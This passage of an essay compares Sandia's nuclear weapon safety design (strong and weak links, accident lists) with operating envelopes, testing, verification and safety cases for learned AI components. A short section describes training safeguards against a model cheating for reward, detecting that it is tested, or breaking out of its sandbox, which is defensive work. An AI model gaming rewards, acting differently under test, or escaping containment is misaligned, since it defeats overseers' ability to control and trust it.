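Rowan also describes a 2007 case in which Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. For 36 hours, the weapons were unguarded and unaccounted for. No component failed, so no calculation of component failures would have predicted the mistake. If the bomber had crashed, the conditional limit would still have applied to the warheads, but the crew would not have known to start the emergency procedures for a nuclear accident.

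The limit is still useful despite these objections. It requires designers to rely on more than one good switch, and to state which protections they are counting and why they consider them independent. But because nobody has observed a failure rate of one in a million, the final figure is best read as a statement of the engineers' confidence in their argument.

### How the current order interprets "prevent"

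The Department of Energy's 2026 order states that measures to "prevent" an unintended detonation can't give absolute assurance, but it keeps prevention as a primary goal. The 2009 version also called such assurance "rarely achievable" and defined the objective as making the likelihood as low as reasonably practicable. The current order keeps nearly the same phrase as a goal for continuous improvement, but adds a more definite minimum.

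This minimum applies to the department's own operations, such as assembling and dismantling weapons. Every credible scenario that could lead to a nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the conventional explosive must have a positive measure that interrupts it, and a second, independent measure that does so if the first fails. Measures that work only in combination count as one. Ideally, the first acts as early in the scenario as practical and the second as late as possible. An operation that lacks the second measure needs the approval of the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security.

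The standard relies on two independent protections, as does the calculation that multiplies their failure probabilities, but it doesn't require those probabilities. An expert group decides whether each measure is effective and whether the two are independent, without having to claim that either fails only once in 1,000 times. This avoids unsupported probabilities, though two weak measures could pass if the group judged them too generously. The order also counts human error, such as a technician's mistake, among the harmful conditions that the measures must address.

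The department keeps the numerical limits for the design of the weapon itself. Like those limits, the two-measure standard covers only what analysts have judged credible.

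## Designing for accidents that nobody listed

In the late 1960s, Sandia's safety engineers began looking for a way to keep a weapon safe in accidents that people had described wrongly or not at all.

The laboratory kept describing accidents. In February 1968 one of its vice presidents, Jack Howard, held what Stevens believes was its first management review of nuclear safety. Howard asked two engineers to decide how much effort should go into defining abnormal environments, and a task group published *Accident Environments* about two years later. Stevens, who headed the new safety department, had to find a new technical approach. As he remembers it, he asked for about half a dozen technical staff and two years of funding, and promised that the department would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or disband.

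### The limits of a stronger bomb

An obvious way to deal with an unknown accident is to build a weapon that can survive almost anything. In Project Crescent, which ran from 1968 to 1970, Sandia and Los Alamos proposed a bomb with a very strong case and thermal insulation, so that neither a crash nor a fire would set off the conventional explosive inside. Calculations and tests on scale models showed that the bomb would have to be several inches wider and correspondingly heavier. Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it.

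A designer who relies on strength still depends on the list of accidents, because the designer has to know the worst one in advance. A case built to survive a crash at one speed may break at a higher speed, and insulation that protects against an hour of fire may not protect against two.

The project produced a safety switch that responded only to a particular series of electrical pulses, which ordinary power from a damaged aircraft would be very unlikely to match. Because this protection came from the type of signal rather than the strength of the case, it didn't depend on how the aircraft had been damaged.

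### What heat did to the circuits

Stevens's department also set out to write a handbook on how common materials behave in accidents. Weapon designers already had handbooks for normal conditions, and he hoped to give them one for fires and crashes, a goal he later called naive.

From 1969 to 1971 the engineers tested bare materials, such as the plastic coating on copper wire. They then moved on to circuit boards embedded in protective plastic. By early 1972 they had found that every combination of board and plastic they tested would char within a certain range of temperatures and heating times. The charred insulation conducted electricity, so designers should expect it to connect circuits that were meant to stay separate.

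According to Donnell, designers had relied on soldered joints to come apart in an accident, or on a short circuit to ground to disable the weapon. But some short circuits caused further faults and made the situation more dangerous. Weaver adds that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact or a stray signal could close a switch. The burned hardware that managers and defence officials saw at Sandia was evidence of this behaviour.

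Better descriptions of accidents could not solve the problem, because the list of accidents was incomplete and the weapon's response was unpredictable even for those on it. Fifty wires, for example, can be paired in 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 ways. If charring could either connect each pair or leave it unconnected, the number of possible results is 2 to the power of 1,225, which has 369 digits. An engineer who knew the exact temperature and duration of a fire might still be unable to say which of these circuits would exist afterwards.

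In one test, engineers sent a very high current through the ground circuit of a board from the W72, a weapon for the Walleye guided bomb. Charring and splattered metal created new conducting paths. Sandia had just finished developing the W72, and the factory had made about five. Sandia's managers urged the government to halt production and recall the finished weapons, and engineers then added fuses to prevent such currents.

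Little is public about the briefings at which officials saw the burned boards. In *Burned Board Briefing Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Pfeiffer asked the government for records of these briefings, which a Sandia documentary had mentioned, but received none. The available accounts come from Sandia staff, some of whom wrote decades later.

Stevens describes one confrontation over the findings in detail. In 1972 the Army was developing Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed missiles meant to destroy incoming warheads. The Army's safety committee, advised by a Sandia engineer, unanimously concluded that the Army's equipment for the warhead would not prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The project office appealed to Carl Walske, who had issued the numerical limits four years earlier.

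The Army's briefer presented a limit looser than one in a million, and Walske asked whether anyone could support even that. After a silence, Stevens said that the Army's estimate might be valid for normal environments, but that the hardware would respond unpredictably in an accident. He did not mention that he knew the estimate came from a computer program whose author had once worked in a Sandia group that dealt only with normal environments. The committee's chairman then said that his group did not recognise Walske's numerical limits. According to Stevens, Walske grimaced, and he later ordered a special assessment of the whole system.

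### Predictable response as the goal

Stevens had told his staff that the new approach should not depend on probability calculations, should rest on a deep understanding of accident conditions, and should use what he called a "simplifying notion". Engineers had been asking how a system would behave in a fire, but his staff asked whether it would behave as they had predicted. This let them choose a behaviour simple enough to predict and design the weapon to behave that way.

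By mid-1969 they had the idea of combining strong links, weak links and a small protected region inside the weapon. They briefed the Department of Defense on it in late 1970 and described it more fully in a 1971 paper that Sandia Laboratories reissued in 1972.

The paper's introduction gives the case against relying on lists. Engineers may have to analyse and test the weapon under every set of conditions that a specification names, however loosely it defines them. Weapons were also becoming more interconnected, so more of their parts could affect safety indirectly. The engineers wanted designs that needed less precise definitions of accidents, and they set three aims:

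- The electrical system should be about as safe as the explosive and nuclear parts, whose own safety limits how safe the whole weapon can be.
- The parts on which safety depends should respond predictably in normal and abnormal environments, and designers should identify and control the properties that make them do so.
- Engineers should have a clearly defined method of assessing safety that suits the design.

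To meet the second aim, designers put a barrier against electrical energy around the few parts needed for detonation. Authorised signals can pass through the barrier only via the strong links. Designers assume that dangerous signals may already be present outside the barrier. They do not have to work out which of the countless possible circuits a fire has created there, because only the protected region has to behave predictably.

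### The lock and the ice cream bar

No barrier or strong link can survive every fire, so designers also need a weak link. Wolfgang explains how the parts work together with an example that does not represent any real weapon. Three switches are in series between the outside of a warhead and the parts needed for detonation. He draws the first two, the strong links, as a combination lock and a padlock, and the weak link behind them as an ice cream bar. The weapon can't work unless the bar is intact and the right size and shape.

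In Wolfgang's first accident scenario, a vehicle carrying the weapon brings down a power line. He assumes the accident has damaged and bypassed the ordinary switch. The ice cream bar is unharmed, so the weapon could still work if energy reached it. The two locks block that energy. He gives each lock a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, so together they meet the limit of one in a million if they fail independently.

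He then adds a fuel fire from the same vehicle. A long enough fire will soften the steel locks, raising their chance of failure above one in 1,000 by an unknown amount, so the calculation for the power line no longer applies. But by then the ice cream bar has melted, so an essential part is missing even if energy gets past the locks. Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race", in which the weak link must stop working before the locks fail.

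He compares it to a fire sprinkler, in which a small tube breaks early in a fire and releases the water. The tube has to break long before the steel sprinkler head fails. The installer doesn't need to know what will start the fire or how hot it will eventually get.

The same reasoning works for the weapon if the links are at the same temperature. As an illustration with invented figures, let the weak link fail at 200°C and the strong links hold up to 600°C:

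| Highest temperature reached | Weak link | Strong links | What prevents a detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200°C | Works | Hold | The strong links block the energy |
| 200 to 600°C | Has failed | Hold | Either link is enough |
| Above 600°C | Has failed | May fail | An essential part no longer works |

Nothing can heat up to 600°C without first passing through 200°C, so the order of failure is the same whether a fire lasts ten minutes or three hours, and whatever is burning. An engineer who relied on strength alone would have to predict the highest temperature of the worst fire. This design doesn't need that prediction, because a hotter fire only changes which row of the table applies, and the weapon is safe in every row.

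In a real fire, the links will not be at exactly the same temperature. In the example, the weak link has to fail before any strong link reaches 600°C, so a strong link at that temperature can be no more than 400 degrees hotter than the weak link. Designers have to show that this holds for many different fires, including ones that heat one side first. Sandia Laboratories recommended placing the links close together so that they are exposed to nearly the same conditions. Variations in manufacture also reduce the margin. If the weak link might last until 220°C and a strong link might fail at 550°C, the margin falls from 400 degrees to 330.

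The engineers therefore have to predict an upper limit on temperature differences inside a weapon they designed themselves, instead of the temperature of a future fire. The limit is much easier to study, since they can put instruments in a test unit, heat it in different ways and compare the results with a model.

Wolfgang credits the weak link with the full one-in-a-million protection in the fire. This confidence comes from knowing that the material always melts at about the same temperature, not from a count of successful tests. Someone who doubts the figure should therefore ask whether the wrong material could get into the part, or whether the part could stay cool while the strong links heated up.

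A part designed to melt protects only against heat. If wreckage crushes a weapon without a fire, that part will remain intact, so either the strong links have to withstand the crushing or another part has to fail before they do. Weaver notes that a weapon of this type has at least a weak link for heat, and that designers are encouraged to include others for impact or crushing. Designers still have to list the kinds of damage an accident can do, but this list is far shorter than a list of accidents.

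### What the list of accidents still does

According to Donnell, one design requirement is that engineers show a weapon is safe "without precise definition of abnormal environment scenarios". They still need a rougher definition, and they use the two lists in several ways.

The list of normal environments limits how easily a weak link can fail, because the link must keep working in every condition in which the weapon has to remain reliable. The Department of Defense gives 155°F (68°C) as an example of an upper temperature for normal environments. A weak link that failed at 60°C would always fail before the strong links as the weapon heated up, but it might also disable a weapon in ordinary storage. Designers have to set the failure point between the top of the normal range and the temperature at which the strong links may no longer be reliable. If the list underestimates how hot a weapon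 gets on an airfield, that range is narrower than they thought.

Engineers also take their test conditions from the list of accidents. They can't test every possible fire, so they have to choose particular temperatures, durations and arrangements. According to Donnell, they write a safety specification for each weapon that explains how the design meets its requirements in every environment from manufacture to retirement, including those in the stockpile-to-target sequence (STS). But the new approach changes which tests are most informative. Although the hottest fire is a good test of a strong case, a cooler fire that heats the weapon unevenly may be a harder test of the order in which parts fail.

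Descriptions of accidents also help engineers find mistakes in their assumptions. Sandia's engineers learned about charring by exposing ordinary parts to the heat of an accident. If they had decided in 1968 that accidents were too varied to describe, they would have had no particular conditions to test, and might have kept trusting the circuit diagrams. Wolfgang likewise traces the need for a systematic approach back to the unexpected cold and heat at Bunker Hill.

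The list defines the accidents to which the one-in-a-million limit applies. A designer may be confident on physical grounds that a weapon is safe in fires nobody has thought of, but has no number to compare with the limit.

### What the approach assumes

The argument from the order of failure covers far more accidents than a list could, provided the weapon meets several conditions.

The protective parts have to be passive. A weak link that melts doesn't need a sensor to detect the fire, a battery to power the sensor or a circuit to trigger a response. Any of these could fail in the fire, and engineers would then have to predict how burned electronics would behave, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

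Designers also have to know how the materials behave. Donnell bases the predictions on inherent properties such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength, and he defines "predictable" as certain to happen based on knowledge and experience. The predictions may be wrong if the factory uses a different material. Checking whether a finished part would perform correctly in an accident often destroys it, so inspectors can't check every part that goes into a weapon. The laboratories therefore control changes to the critical features, verify materials and manufacturing processes, and test samples taken from the stockpile over the years.

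The weapon also needs a state in which it stays safe indefinitely without further action. A nuclear weapon reaches that state when it no longer works. Once the weak link has failed, nobody has to keep controlling the weapon, and another hour of fire doesn't make a nuclear detonation more likely. This advantage is unusual; an aircraft, for example, isn't safe if its engines stop in mid-flight, so its designers can't protect the passengers by making an essential part fail early.

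The weapon also has to stay inoperable. If the weak link recovered as it cooled, a weapon could become operable again after a fire had damaged its strong links. Sandia Laboratories therefore required the weak link's failure to be irreversible. Wolfgang's ice cream bar meets this requirement because refreezing it does not restore the shape his weapon needs.

Finally, safety has to depend on a small number of parts. Donnell calls for at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones, but otherwise for as few critical features as possible. The engineers at Sandia Laboratories warned that adding safety devices might not make a weapon safer, because the devices could interfere with one another and complicated ones might withstand accidents less well. If only a few parts are critical, engineers can study each one thoroughly and examine how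 they affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs, while a thousand form nearly half a million.

### Whether it holds for any accident

Weaver claims that a properly implemented design of this kind meets the numerical limits "regardless of the accident type encountered". Later in the paper, he warns that future accidents or studies may reveal gaps in what engineers understand. His examples are accidents that people had judged infeasible, manufacturing flaws, unexpected effects of design choices, and handlers who don't follow documented procedures. He also points out that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s believed their weapons were safe.

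The two statements are compatible only because of the words "properly implemented". Of the four gaps, the approach best handles an accident that people had judged infeasible. If the accident involves only a hotter fire or a different sequence of familiar damage, the strong and weak links should still fail in the right order. The other three gaps are more serious because they could undermine the assumptions on which that order depends. A batch of weak links made from the wrong material might melt too late in every weapon that used them. An unexpected effect of a design choice could let one event disable two protections that were meant to be independent. A handler's mistake could leave a safety device in the wrong position before an accident began.

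The links are mainly meant to keep out electrical energy, but an explosion or a hard impact can set off a weapon's conventional explosive without any electrical signal. The one-point safety requirement covers detonations that start at a single point. Donnell reported in 2011 that no design requirement existed for an accident that set off the explosive at several points, although designers had to evaluate the possibility and its consequences. The links also don't stop a detonation of the conventional explosive from scattering plutonium, one of the dangers Project Crescent had tried to remove.

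Donnell and Wolfgang are more cautious than Weaver. Donnell defines "assured safety" as safety in any accident scenario, whether or not the designers accounted for it, but he admits that every design falls short in some way of the perfection the term implies. Reviewers from inside and outside the laboratories are supposed to find these weaknesses, while the designers must prove that the weapon is safe. Wolfgang writes only that the approach "may" protect against scenarios that engineers have not thought of.

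Wolfgang's wording seems the most accurate. The approach gives good reason to expect a weapon to stay safe in many accidents that nobody listed, especially those more severe or more complicated than the listed ones. It can't support a claim about every type of accident, because some could involve a form of damage or a manufacturing flaw that the designers did not consider. Its great practical advantage is that engineers can check the assumptions by examining parts, materials and production records, but they can't check that a list of accidents is complete.

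The checks help only if the departments act on the results and the engineers understand what they are checking. Weaver reports that only about half the weapons in the stockpile had the approach in 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended it. The laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s and had lost much of their experience by the mid-2000s, when they began work on the W76-1, a refurbished submarine missile warhead. The new engineers had to find out the reasons for earlier design choices before they could assess the safety of their own.

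## Writing an operating envelope for a learned component

Engineers who put learned components into cars and aircraft also start from a written list of conditions, which they call an operational design domain (ODD). The ODD for a self-parking function might cover mapped car parks in dry weather at up to 10 kilometres an hour.

An ODD resembles the weapon designers' list of normal environments, because the function has to work throughout it. It usually doesn't come with a matching list of abnormal environments. If heavy snow takes a car outside its ODD, the car has to detect this, then hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe. This is a stricter requirement than the weapon's, because a fire melts the weapon's weak link whether or not anything detects the fire.

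### From the function to a list of conditions

"Find people in front of the vehicle" is too vague to test, so engineers first state how far away the system must find a person, how small that person may be, and how long the system may take.

ISO 34503, the 2023 international standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs), groups operating conditions under three main headings: scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, fog and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The manufacturer chooses the ranges, so two companies can follow the standard and write very different envelopes.

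ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although no part has failed. For example, low sun can hide a pedestrian from a camera even when the camera is working and its software runs as written. Engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They remove known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain, and look for unknown ones through tests and road trials. They can't show that no unknown hazards remain, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

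In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component inside it. For a camera system that detects other aircraft, the operational domain might include daylight flights and aircraft up to two kilometres away. The learned component, however, receives only pixels. If each pixel covers half a milliradian, an aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan is ten pixels wide at two kilometres and five pixels wide at four. The component's ODD therefore has to include the target's size in pixels, as well as contrast and blur.

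Engineers have to make this translation for every condition and record it. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on how. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) proposed defining aviation operational design domains by the parameters of the data, whereas road-vehicle engineers usually work from driving scenarios. Using data parameters suits a component that receives measurements, but someone still has to choose them.

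The aircraft detector is a real project that EASA and the company Daedalean studied in 2020 and 2021. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought an AI-based traffic detection system might receive its certificate early in 2026, with further safety assessment once in service.

EASA's rules are still changing. The agency has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a June concept paper extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, and to Level 3, the most autonomous of EASA's three levels. Requirements for particular areas of aviation are to follow.

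### Data and monitoring

The next task is to gather data that cover the ODD. EASA wants the data to be representative, meaning that each condition appears about as often as it does in use, and complete, meaning that no part of the ODD is left out.

A data set that represents ordinary use can contain too few examples of rare combinations of conditions. If dense haze and a badly scratched lens each affect one flight image in 100, independently, both affect one in 10,000. A representative set of 100,000 images would contain about ten examples of the combination, too few to learn from or test on. Engineers can collect or simulate more, but the failure rate on the enlarged set then no longer estimates the rate in ordinary use. For that estimate, they need to keep a separate representative set or give the extra examples less weight.

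A corner case is a situation in which several conditions take rare values at once. The two-year project behind EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* studied how to handle corner cases and how to judge whether data are complete and representative.

Engineers test the finished component on data they kept out of training. They also add a runtime monitor, which can check only the conditions it was built to measure. It might compare brightness, blur and the height of the sun with the limits in the ODD and warn the pilot when one falls outside them.

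### Ten conditions at five levels

Suppose a small driverless bus uses an image detector to find people in its path. Its engineers list ten conditions: the height of the sun, cloud, rain, fog, dirt on the lens, the person's distance, clothing and posture, how much of the person is hidden, and how cluttered the background is. They divide each into five levels.

There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. As with weapon parts, about 3,000 independent tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Testing each combination 3,000 times would require about 29 billion tests, which would take more than 900 years at one image a second.

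Engineers could instead test 3,000 images drawn at random from ordinary service. If the detector made no mistakes, they could claim an average failure rate below one in 1,000. But if the combinations were equally common, a detector with that average could still fail every time in more than 9,700 of them, perhaps including a child in dark clothing on a foggy morning.

Combinatorial testing is a compromise in which engineers choose scenes so that every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of every other condition. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125 combinations. Each scene sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 combinations. Covering all of them takes at least 25 scenes, and known methods can do it with fewer than 50. At 3,000 images per scene, the engineers would need fewer than 150,000 images.

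They can also cover every group of three or four conditions:

| Groups covered | Combinations of levels | Lower limit on scenes | Images at 3,000 per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,125 | 25 | 75,000 |
| Every three | 15,000 | 125 | 375,000 |
| Every four | 131,250 | 625 | 1.9 million |
| All ten | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 29 billion |

Testing conditions in pairs assumes that one or two are enough to trigger any failure that matters. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives some evidence for this from recorded faults in several kinds of ordinary software. One or two conditions accounted for 97 percent of the failures in medical devices but only 76 percent of those in a web browser. None of the failures studied needed more than six conditions.

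This result may not fully apply to learned components. Hand-written rules usually check a few conditions at a time, while a neural network can combine everything in an image. Suppose the detector fails only when low sun, a wet lens and a crouching person occur together. One combination in 125 has all three. Fifty scenes chosen without regard to groups of three conditions would include that combination only about a third of the time, and scenes chosen to cover pairs of conditions may do little better.

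The method also treats each level as uniform. If "light rain" covers everything from drizzle to a steady shower, a test in drizzle provides little evidence about performance in the shower. Schafer's warning about missiles that worked at their hottest and coldest limits but poorly in between applies here. The calculation also omits any eleventh condition, such as reflections from a shop window, until someone thinks of it.

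### Small networks that engineers can check completely

Engineers can best justify an operating envelope for a learned component when the component is a small network with a few bounded numerical inputs. They can sometimes prove that such a network has a particular property for every input in a range, including values they didn't test.

The classic example comes from ACAS Xu, a system for preventing collisions involving unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large table of recommended manoeuvres. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each input has a minimum and a maximum, so the envelope is a list of ten numbers. Each network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

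Each network contains 300 units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For any fixed set of units that output zero, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can check exactly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to check one by one, so the computer has to rule out huge groups of them at once.

For example, a toy network takes one input, *x*, between 0 and 2, and outputs max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1). An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verification program first bounds each term separately. The first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. The program then splits the range at 1. Up to 1, the second term is zero, so the output is *x*, which is at most 1. Above 1, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which equals 1.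 The property therefore holds for every number between 0 and 2, which testing individual inputs could not have shown.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues developed a solver for such problems in *Reluplex* (2017) and tried it on the ACAS Xu networks. They proved for 42 networks that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The proofs took less than eight hours in total. They also tested whether the networks ever give "clear of conflict" the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, which they should not. The solver found an input that broke this rule in 35 of 36 networks. It ran out of time on some other problems.

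A proof of this kind covers the network's arithmetic. It doesn't cover a radar that reports the wrong distance, or show that a pilot or autopilot who follows the advice will avoid a collision. Engineers also have to think of the properties they want to prove. They can state the properties for ACAS Xu in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but this isn't possible for most image detectors because nobody has a formula for, say, the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian.

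For images, engineers therefore usually prove only that small changes to one particular picture can't change the network's answer. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which began in 2020, shows roughly what verification tools can do. Each team's program gets a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or find a counterexample. A tool called α,β-CROWN won every round from 2021 to 2025.

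In 2022 the organisers added an image classifier with 138 million parameters, thousands of times more than an ACAS Xu network has. The problems ranged from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. A proof about small changes to one photograph still covers only a tiny part of an ODD that includes every street in a city. A text benchmark from 2024 used a small classifier that received each sentence as 30 numbers, and the proof did not cover the language model that produced those numbers.

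The favourable case therefore depends on keeping the learned part small. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), similarly recommends technology simple enough for people to analyse how it can fail. Where an operator does use AI, the regulators suggest pairing it with the simplest possible technology to prevent unknown failures from causing harm. This is close to Sandia's reasoning about strong and weak links.

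### Why the method breaks down for language models

A general-purpose language model accepts almost any text. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long.

A one-megapixel colour photograph has far more possible values than this, about 10 to the power of seven million. Engineers can still describe a useful set of photographs by the height of the sun, the rain and the distance to a person, because these physical conditions largely determine how the scene will look. Text is harder to specify, mainly because it has no comparable set of conditions. An engineer could list language, length, topic and tone, but two requests can match on all four and have opposite meanings because one contains the word "not".

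A language model's function is also undefined. The bus detector has to find people, and an examiner can check its answer against the picture. A language model may write a computer program, summarise a contract or answer a question about medicines, and each task needs its own standard of success. This makes the envelope method hard to apply, because its first step, before listing any conditions, is to define the function. Users may also deliberately search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Weapon designers relied on guards, locks and launch controls to stop such people, but anyone can type into a public chatbot.

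A company can still use part of the method by narrowing what its product does. If it uses a language model only to sort English customer letters among five departments, it can define success and have ordinary software reject any answer that isn't one of the five. The letters can still contain anything, but the worst outcome is that a letter goes to the wrong department.

### What developers offer instead of an envelope

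Developers of general-purpose models mostly set limits on what a model can do, not on the conditions it may encounter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes similar policies at other companies, including conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate.

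The developer tests a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, but the tests only sample what people might ask of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures during internal use that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI's later *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This might help companies compare models, but a perplexity score doesn't identify the requests a model will handle safely.

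*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers make a broader argument, called a safety case, for why a system is safe enough to develop or release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". For a weapon, the stockpile-to-target sequence describes that context. A model's developer often doesn't know the context, because other companies decide what to build with the model. The 2024 paper leaves those companies out of its definition of a developer, although they are better placed to write a narrow envelope.

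On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases that cover training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

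The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures:

- Developers review the training tasks and avoid rewarding a model for getting a good score by cheating.
- They track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that would block further progress.
- They run the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and repeatedly try to break out of it.
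- They keep records that the model can't alter.
- A live monitor alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

The guidelines don't cover use of the model, inside or outside the company. This makes the work easier, because the developer chooses the tasks and controls the computers during training, while users choose the inputs after release.

The sandbox is the part of the proposal that most resembles an operating envelope. Engineers can't list every text a model might produce, but they can list the files, accounts and network connections it is allowed to reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a policy of training frontier models without live internet access. The company uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox, and has several layers of protection in case one fails. Once people use the model for practical work, it needs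 wider access, so the list of permitted connections grows and OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks developers to consider whether they have covered all the remaining risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal would be a great improvement on current practice but still worried about its "enumeration pattern", meaning its reliance on listing risks one by one. He doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Sandia's engineers had the same worry about lists of accidents. They could address it by making a few parts fail in a predictable order, but nobody has yet identified parts of a language model that could serve the same purpose.

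## Why learned systems can fail inside and outside their envelope

A 224-by-224-pixel colour image consists of 150,528 integers, each from 0 to 255, so there are about 10^362,507 possible images. Nobody could list or test more than a tiny fraction of them, so it seems that nobody can write an operating envelope for a component that accepts images.

This argument would also rule out claims about weapon safety, since accidents vary just as widely. Suppose an engineer measures the temperature at 1,000 points on a weapon every second during an hour-long fire, and rounds each reading to one of ten levels. There are 10 to the power 3.6 million possible sets of readings, far more than there are images, and finer measurements would increase the number without limit. Weapon designers still make well-supported claims about fires they have never seen, so the number of possible inputs can't be what prevents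 similar claims about learned systems.

### What weapon designers know about untested accidents

Designers can summarise a fire with a few measures of severity, such as temperature and duration, and then test a bounding case, which is an accident at least as severe as all the others in some group. Insulation that survives an hour at 1,000°C should also survive half an hour at 800°C. For fires beyond any bounding case, designers rely on a known order of failure, in which the weak link melts before the strong links weaken. There are exceptions, such as a cooler fire that heats one side first, but a modest number of tests can support claims about many untested accidents.

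Engineers of an image detector have much less information for judging how severe an environment is. ImageNet-C, one attempt at a severity scale, is a set of photographs that researchers damaged artificially at five levels of intensity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested a standard network on it. The network identified 75.9 percent of undamaged photographs correctly. At the highest level of damage, it identified 60.7 percent correctly when the change was in brightness, 19.7 percent for pixelation and 9.1 percent for contrast. The level of damage therefore poorly predicts how hard a picture is for the network, and an engineer who has tested one type of damage has learned little about the others.

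Bounding cases are also less reliable for learned systems. A detector that finds a pedestrian in thick fog will probably find the same pedestrian in thin fog, but this isn't guaranteed, because the network computes its output for each image separately. A weapon, by contrast, must pass through 200°C to reach 600°C.

An ordinary network also has nothing like a weak link. It still produces an answer when given an image unlike any in its training data, often with high confidence, according to *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that combine vision and language. All the models in that test scored significantly lower on the hardest unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

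Researchers who train software to recognise vehicles in radar images divide test conditions much as weapon designers divide environments into normal and abnormal. Their best-known data set, MSTAR, came from a Sandia radar. In the "standard" conditions described in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the radar looks down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. In "extended" conditions, the test angle may be 30 or 45 degrees, the vehicle may be a different version, or the image may contain added noise. The software still has to work in these conditions, unlike a weapon in an accident. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) puts accuracy at nearly 99 percent in standard conditions but describes extended conditions as a significant challenge.

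Viewing angle is a physical measure, so engineers can say how far a test was from the training data. Other measures are weaker. For example, researchers commonly blank out part of an image to imitate a partly hidden vehicle, but *ATRNet-STAR* includes real examples of this that look different.

Engineers can write an envelope, at least for learned components with a defined task. But they usually have no general reason to expect that a component that works at the points they tested will also work between those points or just beyond them.

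### Changes in the inputs

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates distribution shift into several types. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a driverless bus trained in summer encounters snow. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, for example because a new route passes a school and the bus encounters more children. In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes, as it would if a council started using green strips to mark pedestrian crossings instead of cycle lanes.

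Concept shift can make a component fail well inside its envelope. Images of the green strip would look familiar, with ordinary light and weather, so checking them could not reveal the problem. Someone would have to tell the engineers about the new markings, just as weapon engineers need to be told when crews change their storage habits.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) studied a change of inputs in a problem small enough to analyse exactly. A simulated taxi had to pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The researchers computed the best action in every state of a five-job task and trained 100 neural networks to copy those actions, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They then calculated each network's exact chance of finishing the task with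 a model checker, a program that works through every state a network can reach.

Eighty-two of the 100 networks finished all five jobs with certainty and behaved identically. The other 18 failed inside the envelope, even though their training examples had covered every state in the task.

The researchers then gave five of the successful networks more jobs:

| Chance of finishing | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
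|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
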